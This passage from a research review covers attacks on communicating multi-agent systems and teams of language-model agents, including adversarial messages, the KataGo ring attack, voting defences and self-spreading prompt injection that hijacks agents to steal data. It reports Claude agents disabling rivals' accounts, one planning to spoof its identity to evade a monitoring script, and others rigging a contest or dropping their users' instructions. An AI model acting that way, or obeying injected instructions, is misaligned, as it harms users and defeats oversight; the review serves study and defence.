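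The message-free form is immune to this attack because it has no messages to corrupt. But Lee and colleagues never attacked it through its observations, for instance by inserting a car that wasn't there. The small junction was unsuitable for such a test because cars there can't see each other, so without messages they have no way to avoid each other. The closest experiment was in the car park, where Lee and colleagues reduced the number of other cars each car could detect. Even when cars could detect no others, the message-free form succeeded about half the time, and its performance fell roughly half as much as that of two of the established methods.

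That experiment covers missing information, such as when something blinds a sensor, but not false information. A message-free agent estimates its teammates' hidden states from its own observations, so a false observation could distort that estimate as well as the agent's view of the road. The study therefore shows that training can make up for most of what messages provide, but not that a team without messages is harder to attack overall. One security advantage of the design is that the communication module operates only in training, where an attacker on the road can't reach it.

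### Signalling through ordinary actions

Wang and colleagues trained agents to send coded signals through scouting actions, which are moves that barely affect the task itself. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, and a player can use a turn to give a hint about another player's hand. The agents send a coded signal through their choice of hint, in addition to the information the hint openly reveals.

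The best version lets one hint inform three players at once. Suppose player A wants to send the numbers 3, 5 and 6 to players B, C and D. A adds them, divides by 8 and signals the remainder, which is 6. B can see the cards of C and D, so B can work out that their numbers are 5 and 6. These add to 11, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 8. B subtracts this remainder from the signal of 6 to get its own number, 3. C and D find their own numbers in the same way.

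With this code, a four-player Hanabi team averaged 24.91 points out of 25, against 23.81 for the best earlier learning method. Those scores come from the best of several training runs, so a typical run would score lower. In a game where three players each work out a hidden digit from hints, the agents needed 8.63 steps on average instead of about 12.4. In a third game, where agents search a grid for goals that only their teammates can see, they scored 2.17 times as much as the baselines. The agents in the best Hanabi team first learned what to communicate over a direct message channel, and Wang and colleagues then translated the messages into hints. Like Lee and colleagues' message-free team, these agents exchanged messages during training but not in use.

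Few tasks have moves that can serve as signals with so little harm to the task. In his review of 29 publications, Wittner reports that agents that communicate through their actions often do worse than agents with messages because, like Alice in the coin-matching game, they have to use the same actions for the task and for signalling. Lee and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' method to three robotic tasks. In the car park, its best version succeeded 36% of the time, against 64% for the message-free form of their own method. The gap may be partly due to their adaptation, but a car also has no move equivalent to a harmless hint.

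An agent's position can also guide its teammates without any signalling code. Grupen and colleagues trained three pursuers to catch a faster evader. Pursuers that could see one another succeeded even at half the evader's speed. A second team, trained the same way but able to see only the evader, failed once its speed fell to 80% of the evader's. Each of those pursuers had learned to always approach from the same side and couldn't adjust when the evader did something unexpected. This on-off test of observation shows that seeing teammates can matter as much as messages do in other experiments.

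The researchers also measured how well one pursuer's action predicted a teammate's next action. This measure reached 0.375 bits per step for the successful team and at most 0.15 for the others. It can be misleading, because pursuers that react to the same evader may move in related ways without watching each other. Even for pursuers that ignored their teammates, the measure rose slightly at low speeds. The evader followed a fixed formula and never tried to deceive the pursuers, so the experiment didn't test how easily a feint would break up the team.

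### When the opponents can listen

An adversary can exploit messages without altering them. In *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues, 2021), two predators chase two prey. Each predator has a particular target, but only its teammate knows which one, so the predators need to tell each other. A single number is enough for each message. The researchers trained teams with no messages, with private messages and with messages the prey could overhear. They also trained predators that could see their own targets.

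| Predators' information | Average reward over training | Best reward in a run, averaged over runs |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | −119.8 | −43.6 |
| Private messages | −64.5 | −17.6 |
| Overheard messages | −129.2 | −24.0 |
| Own target visible | −50.9 | −18.6 |

Rewards closer to zero are better. Private messages worked about as well as seeing the target. When messages were overheard, the predators' average reward over training was slightly worse than with no messages. Their best rewards still improved by 19.6 points, about three quarters of the 26-point gain from private messages.

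Both measures have flaws. The average includes early training, before the agents had learned much, and it varied greatly. The best reward may come from a moment when the prey had not yet learned to interpret the messages. Being overheard in this game therefore removed between a quarter of the benefit and all of it. The predators learned a working code in both cases, so the loss came from what the prey learned rather than from confusion between the predators. A code with only two meanings is easy to break, and Vanneste and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn to encrypt their messages.

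### When messages help and when they add little

Consistent with the proofs about team planning, Foerster and colleagues point out that agents have a reason to communicate only if there are several of them and each sees only part of the situation. In the experiments, partial views weren't always enough to make messages worthwhile, because memory, a view of one's teammates or better training can supply much of the same information.

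Messages can also matter more when conditions change than when they stay the same. Chen, Baskaran and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Visibility-based Persistent Monitoring*, trained robots to patrol an area, with a penalty that grows wherever nobody has looked for a while. Four robots that had trained as a team of four did almost equally well with messages (a penalty of 44.0 million) and without (46.1 million). The silent robots couldn't see where their teammates were, but they had a coarse map of which places had gone unwatched, which gave them an environmental trace of where the others had been.

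The researchers then trained teams of ten robots but deployed only four, as might happen after a series of breakdowns. The penalty was 98.5 million with messages and 313.7 million without. Nearly all of this benefit would have gone undetected in a test of the full team. Ten robots can cover the area almost without moving, while four have to keep travelling. The messages probably helped the remaining robots notice that their teammates were missing and spread out again.

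Messaging helps less when agents are penalized for using it. Zaiem and Bennequin describe a 2004 experiment by Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Sridhar Mahadevan in which simulated taxi drivers gave up some reward to learn where the other taxis were. As the penalty rose, the number of customers they served fell towards the number served by drivers who didn't communicate. Encryption, signature checks and the risk of attack are also drawbacks of using a channel, but none of these experiments includes them in the reward.

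### Partners that did not train together

The agents in nearly all of these teams trained together, and many are copies of one network. Their codes work because sender and receiver learned them at the same time. The predators' one-number message, for example, could follow either of two equally good codes, since a positive number can stand for either prey. If a researcher paired predators from two separate training runs, they would probably use opposite codes about half the time, and each would then chase the wrong prey. Cars from different manufacturers avoid this problem by using a published message standard, which these agents don't have.

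Agents without a message channel still need shared conventions. A pursuer that always approaches from the left needs partners that leave the left side to it, and a Hanabi player needs partners who know which number each hint stands for. Lee and colleagues' message-free agents may also depend on teammates behaving as they did in training. The members of each team also share a goal, as in the planning proofs, so they had no reason to lie or to expect lies.

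Wittner describes adding a training signal that pushes agents' messages towards natural language. Agents trained this way can work with newcomers, and even with people, without first learning a private code, but anyone who overhears them can understand them too.

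## Attacks on learned messages and on agents that only watch

Researchers have attacked agents that learned to rely on teammates' messages and agents that learned only by watching the opponents they trained against. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2024, so they are more useful for understanding how the attacks work than for assessing current systems.

### A teammate that learns to lie

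In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained teams of simulated robots on a grid. In two tasks, six robots work together to visit every free cell, either in the whole area or only in its right-hand side. Each robot earns a reward for entering a cell that no robot has visited. In a third task, 16 robots travel to separate goals without getting in each other's way. Each robot perceives nearby obstacles, its own position, and either its past route or its goal. It encodes this information as a list of numbers and sends it to the robots in range, which combine it with their own and pass on the result.

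Once a team had learned its task, Blumenkamp and Prorok froze the team and replaced one robot with a selfish one that earned only its own reward. Its training, like CommNet's, used the receivers' networks. The attacker was therefore an insider trained with full knowledge of its victims, but it earned no reward for lying or doing harm.

| Average reward per honest robot | Team trained without messages | Team with messages | Selfish robot joins, silent | Selfish robot joins, sends messages |
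|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the whole area | 63.2 | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 |
| Visit the right-hand side | 38.9 | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 |
| Travel to goals | 22.4 | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 |

With a selfish robot sending messages, the honest robots lost about a third of their reward in the two visiting tasks and 69% in the travel task. The selfish robot earned more than twice as much as when it was silent. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder to reconstruct honest robots' maps from their messages. When applied to the selfish robot's messages, the decoder produced false maps of where that robot had been. When the researchers divided the area so that the robots no longer competed for the same cells, the selfish robot's messages made no difference to any robot's reward.

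In all three tasks, the honest robots working with the liar did worse than a team that never had messages. The comparison somewhat favors the team without messages, because it had no selfish member.

### Altering other agents' messages

An attacker can also change a message slightly without changing the rest of the sender's behaviour. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this on cars that share feature maps, using simulated lidar data based on real drives. Their attacker knew the victim's network and changed each number in one car's message by at most 0.1, choosing the changes that most harmed the victim's detections. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

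With one attacker among two cars, the detection score fell from 82.2 to 7.6 out of 100. With one attacker among four cars it fell from 89.9 to 52.3, and among six, from 92.9 to 76.2. The drop was smaller with more cars because each extra honest message dilutes the false one. Three attackers among six cars brought the score down to 51.6 when each worked alone and to 35.1 when they planned their changes together.

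The attack depends heavily on knowledge of the victim's network. An attacker without it can train a substitute, but two networks trained for the same job represent a scene with different numbers. Changes designed for the substitute lowered the two-car score only to 81.3. When Tu and colleagues let the attacker overhear the victim's channel and train the substitute to produce similar messages, the score dropped to 72.5. Eavesdropping, usually considered a threat to secrecy, also helped the attacker forge messages.

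Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, asked which messages are most damaging to alter. Their attacker also knows the networks, and at each attacked step it changes some of the messages that one agent receives. To choose them, it gives the message from agent j the score

score(j) = Σᵢ |∂L/∂mⱼᵢ|,

where mⱼᵢ is the i-th number in the message and L measures how close the victim is to doing what the attacker wants. A high score means that a small change to the message has a large effect. The attacker alters the highest-scoring messages, picks as its victim the agent with the largest total, and strikes when that total passes a threshold.

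The researchers attacked teams whose agents send each other everything they observe, and teams whose agents send one of four short symbols whose meaning they have learned. The table gives the most damaging result from any attack tested, including older attacks.

| Measure | Shared observations: no attack | Shared observations: attacked | Learned symbols: no attack | Learned symbols: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
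| Agents reaching a goal, out of 3 | 2.70 | 2.27 | 1.85 | 1.47 |
| Prey caught, out of 6 | 3.96 | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.98 |
| Collisions at one junction | 0.01 | 1.64 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Collisions at four linked junctions | 0.14 | 22.0 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

The symbols came out far safer in a test that favoured them. Each symbol is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1, so any two symbols are at least 2 apart. The attacker could move a message by at most 1, too little to turn one symbol into another. A receiver could undo most such changes by rounding to the nearest valid symbol, as Standen and colleagues suggest, and the attacker would then have to replace whole symbols. The symbol teams may also have relied less on their messages. A team that ignored its messages would be immune to this attack, and the study has no team without messages for comparison. In the goal-finding task, using symbols also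 reduced performance considerably with no attacker present.

Timing seems to matter at least as much as the choice of message. At the four junctions, an attack that aimed only to change the victim's action barely lowered the team's reward, from −28 to about −31. An attack that aimed for the action the victim rated worst lowered the reward below −150, even when it picked messages at random. Since a car there can only stop or go, both attacks push it towards the same action. The difference probably comes from when and whom they strike, which also depends on L. One older attack changed the victim's action every time but caused almost no extra collisions, presumably because it struck when stopping and going were equally safe.

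The new method did best in half of the 30 combinations tested, and in those Standen and colleagues report a mean improvement of 42% over earlier attacks. Some attacks accidentally helped the victims. Altering messages in a quarter of the steps raised the number of agents reaching the goal from 2.70 to as many as 2.89, which suggests that the victims had not been well trained.

### Winning by odd behaviour

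*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on agents that exchange no messages. The victims controlled simulated humanoid robots in two-player contests and had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. In one contest, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker, controlled by the attacker, tries to stop it. The attacker couldn't read the runner's network or tamper with its sensors, but it could practise against a fixed copy of the runner without limit. After 20 million steps of training, which took about eight hours on four processor cores, it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

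The attacking blocker lies on the ground in a contorted pose and never stands up, yet the runner falls over without any contact. To test whether the runner's view of the blocker was responsible, Gleave and colleagues fixed the blocker's position in the runner's observations at a typical starting value. The runner then won 99% of games against the attacker. Against an ordinary blocker, whose movements it could no longer see, it lost 78% of games instead of 47%.

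The attacker had found particular poses that the runner's network handles badly. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough, since blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games. The attacker had more ways to do this when the victim observed more about its opponent. In a sumo contest, the attack worked much less well on four-legged robots, which observe an opponent's joints as 15 numbers, than on humanoids, which observe them as 24.

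Go programs are much stronger players than these robots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights, and training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

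KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. At 4,096 positions, where it is already much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97% of games to the attacker. At ten million, which takes more than an hour a move, it still lost 72%. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, without access to that bot's network.

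Repairs have worked only against the attacks they were designed for. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games at positions where the ring trick was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for about half as long again, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions a move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new form of the ring attack beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 positions. The developers added more such positions to the training in February 2024, but another form, with a larger and more oblong ring, beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 positions. The lower win rates suggest that training narrowed the range of attacks, but the May 2024 version still had the weakness.

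### One bad member of a team

KataGo and the runner were built to face opponents, but a member of a cooperative team can also do harm through its actions alone. In the platoon simulations, for example, a malicious car moved back and forth until the others collided. Blumenkamp and Prorok's silent selfish robot did milder harm, reducing the honest robots' reward by 13% and 10% in the visiting tasks and by 4% in the travel task. The same kind of robot did 2.5 to 18 times as much damage when it could also send messages.

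This is the closest any of these studies comes to attacking one task through both routes, but the routes don't give the attacker equal access. The honest robots don't observe their teammates, so a silent robot can't mislead them by how it moves and can only take their cells or get in their way. Part of the loss it causes may also come from the absence of the honest messages its predecessor would have sent. In both versions the robot was acting for its own gain, so neither shows how much damage a deliberate saboteur could do.

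Comparing across studies is also hard. Tu and colleagues' attack was weak without knowledge of the victim's network. Gleave and colleagues' attacker won without that knowledge, but it could practise against the victim for millions of steps, while Tu and colleagues' substitute network got no practice against the victim.

A fair test would need a task in which agents can see each other and exchange messages, such as a pursuit game. Researchers would train one team to use both and another to use observation alone, each with the best available training. The same attacker, with the same knowledge and practice time, would take over one member of each team and try to lower the others' reward through its messages, its movements, or both. Researchers would have to compare the resulting loss with the loss when that member does nothing, since any team does worse when it loses a working member.

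It would be hard to give the attacker equal means on both routes, because a message can contain any numbers while a body has to obey physics. Bad conduct is also easier to notice than a false message. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agent forced to act badly earns less, whereas a false message leaves its apparent sender behaving normally. One solution would be to require both attacks to have the same chance of detection.

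### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to train agents against the attack. For each training example, Tu and colleagues calculate the small change to a message that most harms the current network's output, then train the network to give the right answer anyway. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against a mixture of the contorted blocker and an ordinary one. Other defences change how an agent uses its inputs, for instance by hiding the opponent from it or taking the median of several messages instead of the mean.

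| Defence | Measure | No attack: before → after | Attack: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train against one altered message | Detection score, four cars | 89.9 → 90.1 | 52.3 → 90.0 |
| Take the median of messages | Detection score, four cars | 89.9 → 87.1 | 52.3 → 67.7 |
| Train against both blockers | Runner's wins | 53% → 43% | 14% → about 90% |
| Hide the blocker's position | Runner's wins | 53% → 22% | 14% → 99% |

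Designers who train a network against altered messages have to anticipate the attack. The network trained against one attacker scored 75.3 when three of the four cars attacked together. Training against three raised that to 88.5 and lowered the score by 0.4 points when nobody attacked. When Gleave and colleagues attacked the retrained runner with a new blocker, the blocker won at least as often as the first one had, though it now had to trip the runner physically. Blumenkamp and Prorok's honest robots recovered most of their reward when they could retrain alongside the liar, but the liar was not trained again afterward.

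Sun and colleagues found that training against an attacker worked no better than having no defence. Their results probably differ from Tu and colleagues' because their attacker could replace a message entirely, while Tu and colleagues' could only change it slightly. A network can learn to ignore small changes, but it can't ignore a replaced message without also losing the information in honest ones.

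A learned filter is meant to remove false messages before they reach the part of the network that chooses actions. Sun and colleagues describe a design by Wanqi Xue and colleagues in which one network flags a suspicious message and another reconstructs what an honest sender would have sent. Both are trained on examples that include the true messages, and the design handles one false message at a time. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) bases its defence on neighbours' observable past actions, so it uses observation to protect the message channel. A filter reduces performance whenever it rejects or rewrites an honest message, and it offers no guarantee against an attacker who learns what it lets through.

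Sun and colleagues' own defence does come with a guarantee, which it gets by voting. Suppose an agent receives n messages, of which up to c may be false. In training, it picks k of them at random at each step and learns to act on those alone. In use, it works out an action for every possible set of k messages. It then takes the most common action or, if actions are quantities such as speeds, the median. The median is certain to lie within the range that honest messages support if more than half the sets contain no false message:

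(n − c choose k) > ½ (n choose k).

With eight messages, two of them false, and k = 2, 15 of the 28 possible sets are clean, so the condition holds. With k = 3, only 20 of 56 are clean, so it fails. Some value of k always works if fewer than half the messages are false, but three false messages out of eight require k = 1, so no vote can combine information from two senders. For separate actions such as "left" and "right", the winner also needs more votes than the number of sets containing a false message. With two false messages and k = 2, it needs at least 14 of 28 votes, so at least one clean set must support it.

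This limit is looser than the one in the Byzantine generals problem, because the agent only has to choose its own action and needn't agree with anyone. Sun and colleagues tested the method on nine agents searching for food and ten distributors managing stock. Under the strongest attacks, undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents with no messages. Agents that voted did about as well with one or two false senders as with none. But each vote uses only two messages (k = 2), and reward without an attack rose with k, so the safest settings lose some of the benefit of messages. The agent also has to run its network 28 times for each decision.

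The guarantee depends on a known maximum number of false messages. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) instead assumes that an attacker alters each message with some probability. If that probability is 25% and the alterations are independent, three or more of eight messages will be false in about a third of steps, and the guarantee with k = 2 does not cover those steps.

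Voting also relies on honest messages overlapping. If only one teammate can see a hazard, its warning appears in only 7 of the 28 sets, so it is outvoted as a false message would be.

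## What messages gain and cost for teams of language-model agents

The agents in those experiments had to learn what their messages should contain. Language-model agents can write to each other in plain language from the start, but it is less clear how much this helps them. A team with a message channel may beat a single agent only because it uses more computation or because its members divide the work. An experimenter has to hold both constant to measure what communication adds.

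### A search for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 45 agents the same instructions, a shared forum and a virtual machine each. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to different sections of the projects' core code. The table gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview and the number of tokens (words and word fragments) it generated.

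| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core code only | About 4.9 | 3.2 |

Roughly half of the forum team's finds were outside the core code, where the independent agents weren't supposed to look. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token when those finds are excluded, and the remaining gap could be chance because each method was run only once. But this comparison understates the forum team's finds per token in the core code, because it still counts the tokens the team spent elsewhere. If half its tokens were spent elsewhere, its rate in the core code was about three times that of the independent agents.

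The forum team found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Anthropic explains that the overlap wasn't larger because the forum team looked wherever it expected to find flaws most easily, while the independent agents searched the places they were assigned.

The forum team also had more tokens and more freedom, and its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. A run with 45 agents that had the same tokens and freedom but no forum would show how much the messages contributed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also interprets the result as roughly equal performance per token, but expects real attacks to benefit more from coordination.

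### Agents that met through their side effects

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500. Retrying quickly may help a single agent, but copies of a model tend to choose the same tactic, and it doesn't help when they all use it. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but reports no results for a queue with a forum. A fixed limit on each agent's requests might work just as well and would need no messages.

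Anthropic also gave three copies of a model conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language on a shared machine, and at first none knew about the others. The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work, and assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent planned to spoof through an environmental trace, by making its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

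Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model and counted a truce when all three agents agreed to a resolution. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and with Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, although in some Mythos runs one agent first locked the others out and later reversed this.

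In many of the truces, agents left notes in text files or in the comments attached to code changes, where they apologised, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in. Each agent could already see from the code changes what the others were doing, and the notes added the reasons. The notes probably helped, but only an experiment that blocked them could show whether the truces depended on them. The models that reached truces more often may also have been better at working out that the others had conflicting instructions.

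A truce between agents may not serve the people who assigned the work. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between their languages. In one run, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The other two agents stopped following their users' instructions.

### Dividing the work and talking about it

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) controlled for computation more carefully. It gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget, so each team member could do less reasoning than an agent working alone. In independent teams, a program simply joined the members' answers. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigned work and checked the results. In peer-to-peer teams, all the agents debated with one another. The study used 2025 models, up to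 GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team | Peer-to-peer team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

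Splitting a fixed budget among independent agents, which could not message each other, produced worse results than using a single agent on every task except financial analysis. Teams that communicated and coordinated through messages did better than independent teams on all five tasks. In financial analysis, the independent team achieved about 70% of the centralised team's gain over a single agent, probably because separate agents could search more sources. In Minecraft, messages nearly doubled the team's success, but the team still did much worse than one agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three steps, while the centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check materials that every agent could already see.

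The independent teams are a weak baseline because nobody compared their answers or chose the best one. A team designed to work without messages would probably have done better. On a sixth set of tasks, Terminal-Bench, which uses a computer's command line, the centralised team scored 28% and the independent team 35%. The software and command-line results come from only 20 problems per configuration, so small differences there mean little.

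Kim and colleagues also estimated from the agents' logs how much extra work coordination failures caused. Relative to a single agent, the factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for peer-to-peer teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, where the lead agent can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. Failure rates differed much less. Independent teams succeeded 37% of the time on average, against 46.6% for a single agent, so they failed 1.18 times as often. Teams with messages failed about as often as a single agent. Centralised teams lost track of established facts less often than single agents did, but messages introduced new errors, such as misunderstandings and clashing assignments. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in teams that combined a lead agent with peer messages.

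A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while the peer-to-peer and centralised teams took 26.1 and 27.7. The teams had about a third as many successes per token as the single agent. Since their success rates were similar, the matched reasoning budget evidently didn't cover all the tokens the teams used. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

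### Turning the message tool off

For *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues wrote 652 programming tasks, each with two features that affect overlapping code. Two agents each worked on one feature in a separate copy of the project, and neither could see the other's changes. A program then merged and tested their work. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that wrote both features.

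Removing the message tool made no statistically significant difference to success, although the agents had spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messages did reduce conflicts between edits. Edits conflicted in 29% of the pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 52% of the other pairs. But agents that agreed on who would edit which lines often failed to agree on what the code should do. In 42% of the 50 failures the researchers read closely, the main cause was that an agent received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner weren't following it.

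Newer models merge their work more reliably. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents a forum, a shared code repository, and 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In the largest teams, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also working on each other's code. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

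Even in a simple discussion, agents often fail to share important information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were spread among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17 to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Agents would do better on this task if they gave more weight to a lone dissenter, but a lying agent could then mislead the group more easily.

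### When shared progress pays

Communication can help much more when agents build on partial results. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, explain why with a simple model. Suppose a task has two stages. One agent would need an hour for the first and nine for the second, and another would need nine and then one. Each takes ten hours alone, but if they share the result of each stage, they finish in two. In general, if agent i needs time Xᵢⱼ for stage j, then

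T(independent) = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ, and T(team) = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ.

The team can never be slower in this model, because it uses the fastest agent at every stage. The advantage disappears if there is only one stage, or if the agents all copy the same approach. The model also assumes that sharing adds no overhead and that agents can recognise a real improvement.

Park and colleagues tested communication between agents on 25 puzzle games whose rules the agents had to discover. The agents, which ran on Sonnet 4.6, shared a log, a record of scores and their files. Teams of five solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Park and colleagues calculated that it would take 33 independent agents to match a team of five. All the teams' wins came from four games, and in seven games communication slightly reduced the agents' progress.

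More computation doesn't explain the gain. In one game, the team solved 15% of trials and the best of five independent agents solved about 8%, while a single agent allowed as many moves as all five combined solved none. But the instructions told team members to claim different approaches, so part of the gain may come from dividing the search.

The team of five used about 24 million output tokens, nearly twice as many as five independent agents. Matching the team would take 33 independent agents, which would use 4.9 times as many tokens as the team. Below about 400,000 tokens per agent, independent agents did better. In two games where Park and colleagues cut each agent's moves to a fifth, the team did worse than a single agent with the same total number of moves. On Terminal-Bench, where agents often can't tell whether they are making progress, pairs that exchanged messages succeeded 60.7%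 of the time, compared with 62.4% for the better of two independent agents.

### Shared files in place of conversation

Agents can also share progress without sending messages. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), Tan, Zhou and colleagues let four agents see each other's candidate programs and scores but not send messages. The agents therefore used no tokens to share their work, though they still had to read what they found. At equal spending, the team was 13% ahead of four isolated agents on one optimisation task and slightly behind on another.

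The team's progress then stalled, as it did for agents that worked alone, because each agent stuck too closely to its own past attempts. On one task, 30 more attempts per agent improved the team's best result by 1.4% and cost $24.67. Having every agent discard its history and start again from the team's best program improved the result by 9.2% and cost $15.32. Restarting also improved the result of the agents that worked alone, by 7.0%. With three runs of each, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

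In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) had up to five agents write code in one shared document. To claim a piece of work, an agent wrote its name beside it, waited 50 milliseconds and checked that the name was still there. Across six tasks, working in parallel ranged from 21% faster to 39% slower than working in sequence. The parallel agents also wrote up to 189% more code, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from coordination. Like Tan and colleagues, Pugachev did not compare these agents with a team that exchanged messages.

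Abrahamsson and colleagues ran the most reliable test of coordination through traces, and a second researcher rebuilt and repeated it. Four agents had short calculations to do and a shared place to store notes, but nothing told them it was shared. Two of them each had half of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and another the digits of 659838 (39). Both had to submit the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number.

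With the shared store, both agents answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in the other, but with private stores they did so in no runs. When the researchers removed the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting" from the instructions, GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries in only 1 of 50 runs, down from 50 of 50. The agents looked at the store only once, at the start, before their partners had written anything.

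Models also differed in whether they wrote anything down. Agents nearly always read another agent's entry when one was visible. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents read each other's entries in every valid run of the main experiment, but Sonnet 5 agents did so in only 2 of 50, although they had shared code well in Anthropic's game-building test.

The entries didn't show who had written them. In one run, two agents with unrelated calculations saved their answers under the same name. One of them read the other's 77, recognised that it was wrong and submitted its own answer, 52. The agents with the shared problem couldn't check this way, because each needed a number from its partner that it couldn't calculate itself. A false number in the store would probably have ended up in the answer.

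## How one compromised language-model agent affects the others

A false number in a shared store can spoil an agent's answer, but it can't give the agent a new task the way a sentence can. When a car receives a radio message, its software puts each value into a fixed place in a formula, and no value an attacker sends can rewrite that formula. A language-model agent, by contrast, receives its developer's instructions, the user's request, the documents it has looked up and other agents' messages as one run of text, and has to work out from wording and labels which parts to obey. A message can therefore change the agent's goals as well as its beliefs, and one of the new goals can be to pass the message on.

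*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that another agent's message should remain a limited contribution to the receiver's work, and that trouble starts when the receiver trusts it by default. A narrower format can help. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) attacked a team of trading agents through data that was mostly prices and technical indicators. The software arranged the input in tables, the agents treated the injected text as numerical evidence, and the attack failed. An attacker could still falsify a price, though, and agents that accept only numbers in fixed fields lose much of what makes language useful for dividing up work.

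### How an instruction spreads

Much of the research on how an attack spreads between agents in a team builds on *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024). The paper describes an attacker who hides instructions in an email, a PDF or a web page. The agent that reads them drops its own task, follows them and copies them into its output, which the next agent reads. The instructions can give different jobs to agents with different tools. Stealing data, for instance, requires one agent to read the document, another to fetch private records and a third to write code that sends them out.

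Lee and Tiwari tested teams running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent could see only part of the team's messages, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw everything, because a single agent that failed to copy the text broke the chain. An instruction that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent. GPT-3.5 teams were harder to infect, but mostly because the model made mistakes. GPT-4o ignored the instruction in 66% of the failed attacks on it, compared with only 9% for GPT-3.5, which more often garbled the copy, confused the instruction with the user's request or did nothing useful.

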